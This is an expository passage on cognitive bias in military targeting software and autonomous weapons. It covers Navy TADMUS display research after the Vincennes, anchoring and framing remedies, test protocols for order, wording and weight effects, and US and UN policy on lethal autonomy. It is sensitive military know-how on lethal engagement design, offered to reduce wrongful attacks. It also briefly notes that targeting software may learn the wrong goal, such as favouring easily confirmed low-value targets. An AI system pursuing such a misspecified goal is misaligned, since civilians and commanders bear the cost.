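An officer who learns before a deployment how often the software fails must still apply that knowledge to each contact, sometimes within a minute, using whatever the screen shows. Designers can change what the screen shows and when, and instructors can change how officers read it. Nearly all the evidence on these remedies comes from surveys and from simulated or civilian decision-support systems. For an autonomous weapon, these remedies matter only where a person supervises it or when people choose its thresholds and weights beforehand.

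### The Navy's response to the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces part of the crew's error to the ship's displays. The crew had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, and five people at separate consoles reported that the aircraft was descending. Their screens did not show its earlier altitudes, so operators had to remember them and calculate the change themselves, often while switching between several contacts.

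The programme built a prototype for the captain and the tactical action officer, who run the ship's defence together. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe it as a "status" display, which shows the situation and the reasons for an assessment. A "command" display shows only an instruction, such as "engage", and the user has to infer the reasons. The designers also chose not to filter the data, so an officer could always look up the raw readings.

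One panel plotted the selected contact's altitude and distance over time, so that a descent appeared as a falling line. It replayed this history each time an officer selected the contact, and marked the ranges of the contact's and the ship's weapons. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions it required. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon, which the officer could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

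A third panel showed the responses that the ship's orders required. Each response had a bar that ran from the earliest to the latest point at which it would work, and a pointer showed how close the contact had come. Colours distinguished completed actions from those still to do. The designers added this panel because crews in earlier trials had often failed to take required defensive measures. But it is partly a command display, so if the crew has misidentified an airliner, the bars could prompt them to fire at it.

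The altitude graph has a similar limit. If the Vincennes crew asked about the wrong track number, as later analysts proposed, a graph would have shown them a real descent by a different aircraft. The graph would have prevented a mistake in mental subtraction, but it might have made a mix-up of tracks more convincing.

### What the Navy's tests found

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) tested an early version of the system with eight expert teams. Each team ran two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with its current displays alone and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in total. The scenarios presented many ambiguous contacts in a short time.

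Teams using the prototype identified more of the contacts that five independent experts considered critical, early and midway through the scenarios. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams using the prototype were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time reading sensor data to one another. The prototype did not change how often teams warned contacts or illuminated them with radar.

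These are good results for a small trial, but they don't show that the prototype reduced bias. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often crews attacked neutral aircraft, the error that had helped prompt the programme. A display that only made crews readier to act would also produce more timely defence, although the unchanged number of warnings is some evidence against this. The researchers also lacked the resources to test the panels separately. Officers looked most often at the panels for quick decisions. They rated the list of evidence for and against highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft, but their ratings don't show whether it improved their decisions.

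Users' opinions of an interface can be a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Schmorrow (1998) tested the second version of the prototype against targets for task completion, ease of use and satisfaction. It met only the satisfaction target. All the participants enjoyed working with it, but they missed the goal of completing 90 percent of their tasks.

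The programme's last experiment combined the prototype display with training. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, describe 96 Navy officers in 16 teams, half with both the display and the training and half with neither. They cite an analysis that found better decisions in the group that had both. The researchers could not assign officers to the two groups at random, and because the same officers received both the display and the training, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

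Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the training took about five and a half hours, and they estimate that all the programme's courses together would take twelve and a half. Teams used the prototype to replay their own scenarios and pause at difficult moments. In one, an aircraft comes within firing range while still in its own country's airspace, where the rules don't yet allow the ship to warn it. This practice shows crews where their orders conflict with the time available, which no screen design can do by itself.

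### Judging before seeing the advice

If an officer has to record an estimate before the machine's recommendation appears, the recommendation can't anchor that estimate, and any disagreement becomes visible. Suppose the officer's own evidence suggests a 40 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile, or odds of 2 to 3. The system has separate evidence that is four times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a civilian one. Together, they give odds of 8 to 3, or 73 percent. If the officer had first seen "80 percent hostile" on the screen and then answered 70, nobody could tell how much of the 70 came from the officer's own evidence. Combining the two figures could count the system's evidence twice.

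Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helps. Answering first may also have a drawback if people anchor on their own answer instead of the machine's, as some participants may have done.

A second question might reduce that problem. Lord, Lepper and Preston found in 1984 that asking people to consider the opposite view made them less likely to interpret evidence as supporting their existing beliefs. In a 2009 experiment by Herzog and Hertwig, people estimated a quantity twice. The average of the two estimates was more accurate when, before making the second, people imagined that their first was wrong and thought about why. Before allowing a revision, a console could ask the officer for one reason the first estimate might be wrong.

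Requiring an officer to enter a judgment does little good if the officer has no independent information to base it on. If the screen shows only a missile symbol generated by the software, an officer who enters "missile" is repeating the software's conclusion, and the system may then record this as independent agreement.

### Rival hypotheses and both sides of a probability

The wording of a question can push an estimate upwards. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. In one part of the study, some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such opposite questions should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions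 they added up to 110 percent.

If the excess of about ten percentage points is split evenly between the two questions, asking "How likely is it that this aircraft is hostile?" raises the estimated chance of hostility by about five points, and asking how likely it is to be civilian lowers it by about five. An estimate of 72 percent under the first question would be 62 percent under the second. With an engagement threshold of 70 percent, the ship would fire after the first question but not after the second.

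Friedman recommends estimating the chances of several possibilities together. In 2002, for example, American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. They might have been less confident in that explanation if they had compared it with the possibility that the tubes were for ordinary rockets, which turned out to be true. Friedman's survey measured the bias but did not test this remedy. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about the location of enemy units reduced confirmation bias among Army intelligence analysts.

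A list of possible identifications helps only if it includes the right one. A choice between "F-14" and "other Iranian fighter" would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, because the aircraft they shot down was a civilian airliner. The way designers divide the list could also create a framing effect, since three entries for kinds of attacker and one for "civilian" may make an attack seem more likely.

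Showing both sides of a probability is simpler. "70 percent hostile, 30 percent not hostile" gives an officer the same information as "70 percent hostile" but makes the second possibility explicit. Zhang and colleagues tried a standard sentence with language models, and it removed nearly all the effect of wording. People may respond less consistently, because an officer who reads both numbers can still focus on the first.

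### Confidence figures and test history

An operator can use a confidence figure to judge how far to rely on the machine in a particular case. Without one, the operator may give a doubtful classification as much weight as a clear one. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) cite a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey reported that automation bias tends to be worse when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence case by case.

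But the figure can become an anchor, and it may be wrong. A record of past performance lets an operator correct it. If only 75 of every 100 test contacts that the software rated at 90 percent were hostile, the screen could show "75 of 100" beside the rating. People do respond to such information, as the West Point cadets did when the experimenters falsely described an adviser as extensively tested. But a test history helps only if it is true and comes from conditions like the operator's. Patriot's reputation from 1991, for example, was a poor guide to its reliability in 2003.

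Researchers can test different versions of such displays before a military adopts one. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a repeatable way to do this, using simulated AI-aided target recognition on a shared digital map.

### Why explanations can backfire

An explanation should let an operator compare the machine's reasons with other evidence and reject a recommendation that rests on a mistake. But some of the studies reviewed by Jovchevski and colleagues found that explanations did not systematically stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to do so. This fits earlier findings that explanations tend to increase trust in a system whether or not that trust is warranted.

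A likely reason is that most explanations give only the case for the recommendation. For Flight 655, an explanation could have read "hostile because it took off from a military airfield, is flying towards the ship and has not answered warnings". Each of those reasons would have been true, and together they would have been more persuasive than the word "hostile" alone. In the Israeli experiments, the extra detail that closed the gap between the system and human analysts may have persuaded officers in the same way.

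An explanation that also lists the evidence against the recommendation, as the Navy prototype did, gives the operator grounds to object. The operator still needs to be able to check the explanation. "Matches the shape of a missile launcher" is much more useful to someone who can look at the image than to someone who sees only a coloured square.

### Questions and warnings that make the operator stop

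In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, three-quarters of the pilots using an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted that advice. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the operator never looks at evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which the operator sees that evidence but follows the machine anyway out of excessive trust. They propose two tools to counter both, although they are mainly concerned with strong bias.

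A reflection machine asks users questions about a system's recommendation. Haselager and colleagues developed the idea for medical decision support, where the machine might ask a doctor why the system made its recommendation, what else could explain the findings, and what the system might have overlooked, without offering a competing diagnosis. A defeater supplies a specific reason for doubt. An undercutting defeater challenges the data behind a recommendation, while a rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion. On the Vincennes, an undercutting defeater might have warned that the identification equipment was still pointing at the airfield, and a rebutting one that the aircraft had been climbing since take-off.

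Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters more suitable for countering automation bias. This makes most sense when the bias is weak, because the defeater shows operators evidence they didn't look for. Operators with strong bias have already seen such evidence and discounted it, so a warning that the data are unreliable might work better, since it weakens their reason for trusting the machine.

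They also argue that a reflection machine is less likely than other software to cause automation bias because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This is only partly convincing, since a question can suggest an answer. Asking "Could this aircraft be preparing a low-level attack?" would have strengthened the expectation that had already misled the crew of the Vincennes. The assumptions of whoever decides which questions the software may ask can also influence the operator.

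*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* is a work of philosophy and reports no new experiment, though it cites research suggesting that tools of this kind can improve critical thinking. It acknowledges that reflection takes time, that answering the questions can become routine, and that people given too many defeaters can become overloaded or ignore them all.

The last problem arises partly because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose ten recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and a defeater appears for nine of the ten but also for 20 percent of the correct ones. The operator will see 207 defeaters, and only one in 23 will accompany a real mistake. Most operators would soon learn to click past them. If defeaters appeared for only 2 percent of correct recommendations, almost one in three would be justified. Designers therefore have to measure how often defeaters are wrong,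 as they would for recommendations.

Operators also check more carefully when they expect to be held accountable for the result. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of commission and omission when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. This is an argument against holding commanders accountable mainly when they override a system, as the TNO framework would. A commander who must justify both approvals and vetoes has a reason to check both.

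### Instructions that name the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the problem. Wickens and colleagues added a passage about the age of reports to their instructions, which reduced anchoring but did not eliminate it. The passage probably helped because it gave people a reason to discount particular evidence. Telling them to ignore a number altogether seems less reliable. *Anchoring and Judgment Bias* reports that people told to disregard an anchor were less affected by it overall, but they managed to disregard only a relatively low anchor, not a relatively high one. The task was to judge frequencies, so the difference may not apply to threat estimates. If it does, an officer would have more trouble disregarding a mistaken "95 percent hostile" than a mistaken "5 percent".

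A display can repeat an instruction when it matters. The Navy prototype showed each alert's age because officers cared more about that than about when the alert occurred. A label such as "Course report, 55 minutes old" gives much the same warning as the passage Wickens and colleagues used, but the officer does not have to remember it.

### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether a brief warning about overconfidence would help. The officials in the survey were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time. Before the questions began, 689 randomly chosen officials received a short text and a graph describing this pattern in earlier groups, and spent an average of two minutes on them. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

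Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between an estimate and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false.

| | Two-minute training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.274 | 0.291 |
| Average distance of estimates from 50 percent | 23 points | 28 points |

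The difference in Brier scores is a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual officials' scores varied. This is a small effect by researchers' usual conventions, but impressive for two minutes of training. Even so, the trained officials did worse, on average, than if they had answered "50 percent" to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

About 91 percent of the improvement came from greater caution. The training did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones. In targeting, such caution would affect real attackers and airliners alike. Suppose an officer who would have rated a contact at 78 percent now rates it at 73. If the engagement threshold is 75 percent, the ship holds fire. The commander could have achieved much the same result without the training by raising the threshold.

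That may still be the right correction, because a 75 percent threshold is meant to prevent attacks on contacts less likely than that to be hostile, and when an overconfident officer estimates 78 percent, the true probability may be closer to 55. But the survey asked mostly about world affairs, and each official took it once, so Friedman could not measure whether the effect lasted or carried over to decisions at a console.

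*Debiasing Decisions* gives more reason for optimism about longer training. In two experiments that followed participants over time, a single computer game or instructional video reduced bias, with medium to large effects. The first experiment covered confirmation bias and the second anchoring, among other biases. Games and videos can teach people to recognise a bias when they have time to think, but an operator with a minute to decide also needs practice on the actual equipment, including cases where it makes mistakes.

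### An engagement screen, before and after

The two invented screens below describe the aircraft from the earlier worked example, which left an airfield that fighters use and then climbed inside a civilian corridor. Based on all the evidence, there is a 50 percent chance that it is hostile.

| Part of the screen | Version that invites anchoring | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | HOSTILE: PROBABLE F-14 | Track 27: identity unresolved |
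| Estimate | Threat 80% | 50% hostile, 50% not hostile (airliner, friendly aircraft or false track) |
| Test history | None | In tests, 44 of 100 contacts with this score were hostile. No tests near a busy airport |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet | Graph of the past four minutes, showing a steady climb |
| Evidence | Left military airfield. Refuses to answer warnings | For: left an airfield that fighters use. Against: climbing, inside civilian corridor. Not counted: no reply, because warnings went out on a military channel only |
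| Time | Flashing countdown | 2 min 40 s until the last effective moment to fire |
| Choices | Large "Engage" button, small "Cancel" | "Call on civilian channel", "Ask another ship", "Hold" and "Engage", all the same size |
| Sequence | Heading and estimate appear first | Evidence appears first. The system's estimate appears after the officer enters one |

The first screen shows a label and a number that the software set after the first cue and never revised. The revised heading doesn't state an identity, and the estimate includes all the evidence. The revised screen also lists what "not hostile" covers, so the officer doesn't read the other 50 percent as a single alternative. The test history shows that the software slightly overestimates hostility at this score, and that nobody has tested it in a place like this one.

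The graph replaces a number that the officer would have to remember and compare. The revised screen now shows the evidence on both sides and describes the aircraft's silence without calling it a refusal. It also explains why the silence should not be treated as evidence, which an officer might forget under pressure.

A flashing countdown suggests that something must happen before it reaches zero. The revised version shows the same deadline as time the officer can use, and two of the four buttons offer ways to use it. Making the buttons equal avoids presenting an attack as the default. Asking for the officer's estimate before showing the system's number keeps that number from anchoring the officer, but this makes sense only while there is time. With less than a minute left, the software should skip the request and show everything at once.

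No experiment has tested this combination, and some of the changes could interfere with one another. The revised screen has far more text than the first, and an officer watching a dozen contacts may read only the heading. A designer would have to find out which lines officers use and remove the rest.

### Delay, workload and wrongful rejection

The Navy's early trials had between 11 and 14 contacts of interest in about 25 minutes. If a remedy added 30 seconds of questions for each of 12 contacts, it would take six minutes, nearly a quarter of the time. The crew would have less attention left for the contact that was attacking. Asking the questions only about contacts near the engagement threshold, where a small change in judgment is more likely to alter the decision, would save time. But it would miss confident mistakes, such as an airliner that the software rates as 98 percent likely to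 be hostile.

A remedy can also make operators reject good advice. For example, if 900 of a system's 1,000 recommendations to attack are correct, a reflection machine that makes operators more sceptical of all of them may lead operators to reject some of the correct ones.

| | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
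| Total errors | 105 | 165 |

The remedy halves wrongful attacks but increases total errors by more than half. It prevents 30 wrongful attacks and adds 90 missed targets, so it is worth using only if a wrongful attack is more than three times as bad as a miss. The same ratio sets an engagement threshold, and the people who choose a remedy should use the same value for both. Collins saw a similar trade-off in the student-prediction experiments. If an experimenter counts only the bad advice that people reject, almost any source of doubt will therefore look like an improvement.

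Forced first judgments, reflection machines and most explanations work only if the operator has time and has information that the machine has not already used. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either. If a reflection machine had prompted them to consider what else the contact could be, they would have had no quick way to find out. Altitude graphs, age labels and two-sided probabilities need less time because designers do most of the work in advance, but they can't supply missing evidence. A defeater could have helped the crew if it had been brief and new to them, for example a notice that the battery had not loaded the codes for a mode that all coalition aircraft used.

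Sometimes the shortage of time is a commander's choice. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the officers using Lavender had no reasonable opportunity to check its recommendations, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Correcting that would have required giving the officers more than 20 seconds, which a reflection machine could not have done.

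## Tests and rules for biased decisions

Before deployment, a test team can check whether officers catch wrong recommendations in 20 seconds. If they don't, a rule can require longer reviews. Teams can also test for anchoring, framing and badly chosen goals by changing one thing at a time and counting how often the decision changes, as FrameBench-HPS did with the wording of probabilities.

### Four tests and their pass marks

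The pass marks below are illustrative. A military would need stricter ones for a weapon that fires by itself than for software that sorts reports.

| What the team changes | What it measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which the same reports arrive | How often the decision changes, minus how often it changes when the team repeats the same run | Under 2 percentage points |
| The wording of identical odds | The same difference, counting "strike", "hold" and "look again" as separate answers | Under 2 percentage points |
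| The weight on civilian harm, across a plausible range | Cases in which a higher weight selects a more harmful option | None |
| Whether operators see the system's advice | The cost of their errors, and the errors that wrong advice adds | Lower cost than operators or software alone, and few added errors |

To test whether the order of reports affects a decision, the team should keep the time of each observation fixed and change only when each report arrives, since it can be right to give older observations less weight. Seven reports have 5,040 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so for longer sequences the team has to test a sample of the orders. If a weapon fires as soon as its estimate crosses a threshold, the team must record whether it would have fired at any point in the sequence, as well as its final estimate.

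Language models also vary between identical runs. Suppose a team gives a model the same 200 briefings twice, and the recommendation differs in 12 cases, or 6 percent. The team then reverses the order of the reports in each briefing, and the recommendation differs from the first run in 44 cases, or 22 percent. The order effect is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the model fails the test. If 38 of the 44 changes favour attack when the alarming report comes first, the model is giving early evidence too much weight. An even split would suggest that its recommendations are generally unstable.

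Showing that a model passes takes more data. If reversal and repetition each changed 6 percent of answers, 200 briefings would leave a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out a 2-point effect. The team would need roughly 1,100 briefings to rule it out.

A wording test checks whether decisions change when the same probability is described as "70 percent hostile" or "30 percent not hostile." Software that receives only a probability passes automatically, but the people who read its output may not. An officer who sees both wordings may notice that they mean the same thing, so the team should randomly assign each officer one. Showing that approval rates differ by less than 5 percentage points could take about 770 independent decisions under each wording.

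**Weights.** A change of decision is not necessarily a fault here, because weights are supposed to affect decisions. But raising the weight on civilian harm should never make the system choose a more harmful option. Suppose it chooses option 1, with military value V₁ and harm H₁, at weight w₁, and option 2 at a higher weight w₂. Each option must score at least as well as the other at the weight where the system chose it:

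V₁ − w₁H₁ ≥ V₂ − w₁H₂ and V₂ − w₂H₂ ≥ V₁ − w₂H₁

Adding these gives (w₂ − w₁)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0. Since w₂ is larger than w₁, H₁ cannot be smaller than H₂. Even one exception means there is an error, such as a reversed sign or a harm estimate that changed between runs.

The team should also list every case in which the choice changes within the plausible range. In the earlier example of two strikes, the system picks the less harmful one at any weight between 4/3 and 6. The choice therefore stays the same across a plausible range of 2 to 5, but changes within a range of 1 to 3. Someone with the authority to make that value judgement should decide each of these cases. Reviewers should write down their ranges before they see the software's default, or the default may anchor the ranges too.

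**Advice.** Suppose operators judge 900 airliners and 100 attackers. Without advice from software, they attack 90 airliners and miss 20 attackers. With advice, they attack 54 airliners and miss 22 attackers. If a false attack is nine times as bad as a miss, the weighted error total falls from 830 to 508, a large improvement. But suppose the software alone would have attacked 45 airliners and missed 30 attackers, for a total of 435. The combination then fails because it does worse than the software alone, although a military might still keep the operators for situations that the test did not include.

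The average can also hide automation bias. If operators attacked 5 of 45 airliners without the software, but 18 of the same 45 when the software wrongly labeled them hostile, the wrong advice added 13 mistaken attacks. Wrong advice should be about as rare in such a test as it is in service. Instructors could achieve this by planting occasional errors in routine training over several months.

### Turning policy into engineering requirements

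A contractor has little reason to run these tests unless the contract requires them. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 risks collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. The report, from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, phrases each risk as a question and groups the questions into 13 dimensions, including the adequacy of testing, human-machine teaming, records of what the system did, and the length and area of a mission.

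An engineer can turn each question into a "shall" statement that a contractor must satisfy. For example, "Does the order of reports affect the recommendation?" could become "Reversing the order of reports shall change no more than 2 percent of recommendations beyond normal variation." A requirement that the system "shall minimise bias" would be much weaker, because nobody could tell whether a contractor had failed it.

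Stumborg and colleagues also want a mandatory key performance parameter for features that enable ethical use. Key performance parameters are among the requirements that matter most in judging a weapons programme. Commanders could use the same questions as a checklist before an operation. At a minute each, 565 questions would take more than nine hours, so commanders would have to shorten the list, and their choices would determine which biases they looked for. In the summary of the 13 dimensions, bias appears only under civil and natural rights, which concerns uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. A buyer worried about anchoring in threat assessment would have to add questions about it under testing or teaming.

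Browne and Bailey start from technology readiness levels, the scale from 1 to 9 that the Pentagon uses to rate a technology's maturity. A prototype can reach level 7 by working in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five further criteria: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each before deployment, so excellent accuracy could not make up for poor alignment.

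Alignment here means that a system's objectives and behaviour match the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. Testers would put the system through varied and hostile scenarios, and it might pass if it never broke certain constraints. Complete assurance is probably impossible. Even 300 independent tests without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 1 percent, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tests.

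This definition also takes the commander's goals as given. A system could pass an alignment test by applying a threshold that had been lowered to meet a quota, so the weights and thresholds need a separate review. Governance also matters because retraining can change a model's behaviour, so a system that was ready at deployment may not stay ready. A pass should therefore apply only to the version tested.

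### What American policy and the Political Declaration require

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons need realistic testing, operators need training and interfaces they can readily understand, and senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Stumborg and colleagues reported in December 2021 that no weapon had yet required such a review.

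*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote after the 2026 Iran campaign began, still describes the Directive as the principal policy on lethal autonomy. The Directive's testing requirement is broad enough to include all four tests above, but it doesn't set a maximum change rate or a ratio of false attacks to misses. Two programme offices could therefore both comply with very different engagement thresholds.

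The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on endorsing states to minimise unintended bias, give military AI explicit and well-defined uses, and train personnel well enough to mitigate automation bias. It leaves each state to decide how much training is enough. More than 50 states had endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2024, but it is not legally binding.

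### The UN talks

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that works by consensus. The convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems produced a draft dated December 18, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). Under the draft, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A separate provision covers unintended bias, "including bias in data sets".

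The draft also had provisions on goals, under which states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted stricter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The status of other objects can depend on how they are used, so a bus that carries soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning and a civilian vehicle by the afternoon.

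At the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the references to bias, and a delegation supported the provisions on both unintended and automation bias, according to a United Nations transcript. The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, after major cuts. Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The adopted text may therefore differ from the earlier wording on automation bias.

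In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 compared the adopted report with a June draft. The magazine reported that the group had removed the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group also removed the limit on the number of engagements and the rule against changing targets or mission parameters without human approval. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. Turkey argued that a learning system could not be expected to be absolutely predictable, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. Italy argued that traceability and explainability help people identify potential biases.

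A delegate from the University of Nottingham responded to the complaint about clarity by defining predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions. Paired tests could measure predictability in this sense. For instance, states could agree on how often the order of reports may change a decision, without requiring anyone to predict every action.

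The convention's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

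### Biases that the rules name

None of these instruments addresses anchoring or framing by name.

| Instrument | Automation bias | Anchoring and framing | Goals, weights and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Implied by training and interface requirements | Implied by testing | Implied by testing and senior review |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Named | Implied by "unintended bias" | Implied by "well-defined uses" |
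| UN draft (December 2025) | Named | Implied by "unintended bias" | Limits on targets and missions named, but not weights or thresholds |

A rule on automation bias covers an officer who anchors on a machine's recommendation. It doesn't cover a planner who anchors on a default weight, or a language model that gives different advice when a briefing describes losses instead of gains. The UN draft's term "unintended bias" could include both, but its only example is data sets. A contractor could audit the training data and report that it had complied without ever testing whether reversing the order of the evidence changes the system's output.

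### Whether rules for weapons should cover advice

Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. They think policymakers wrongly presume that such software preserves human judgement, and have therefore neglected it. By the time an officer sees a ranked list, the software has already narrowed the choice. It may also have learned the wrong goal, such as favouring easily confirmed low-value targets over more important ones.

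One proposal would extend the Directive to systems in which AI generates targets and a person approves them. A named person would be accountable for each engagement, operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare. Without this change, a manufacturer could avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by adding an approval button, even if the officer pressing it had only 20 seconds to decide.

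Careful review would take time, but perhaps less than its critics fear. The White House figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign comes to about 342 a day. Spending half an hour on each would take 171 hours a day, or about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing targets at several stages would take more, and so would reviewing recommendations that never led to a strike.

One argument for regulating decision support separately from weapons is that a broad rule would cover too much software. Decision support includes maps, databases and hand-written rules, and a legal review of every program that contributes to an attack could overwhelm the reviewers. Some rules for weapons, such as self-destruct requirements and limits on autonomous engagements, also make little sense for a program that only ranks intelligence reports. The main danger of such a program comes from how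 people use it, so it needs tests with operators. Governments can also address decision support outside weapons rules. The Political Declaration already covers it, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new UN forum on military uses of AI.

The UN group's adopted definition makes the boundary less clear. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the looser wording could include parts of a network merely because they can contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva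 Conventions, which requires its parties to check the legality of new weapons. The same target-ranking program could fall within the definition when it sends its rankings to a weapon that can fire by itself, but not when it sends them to an officer.

The wording of an order could also decide whether the definition applies. In a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguishes between a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system makes its own selection. The weapon clearly meets the definition only in the second case. "Attack the six vehicles at the bridge" and "attack armoured vehicles near the bridge" might therefore fall under different rules, even if the same six vehicles are the only ones there.

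Governments could avoid part of this dispute by basing each duty on what the software does. Any program that scores or ranks targets would have to pass the tests of order, wording and weights, whether a person or a machine fires. Programs that advise people would also need the test with operators. Limits on area, duration and number of engagements would apply only to systems that can fire by themselves. Unlike a map, which would need no tests, Lavender would need all four, even though the Israeli military calls it a database.
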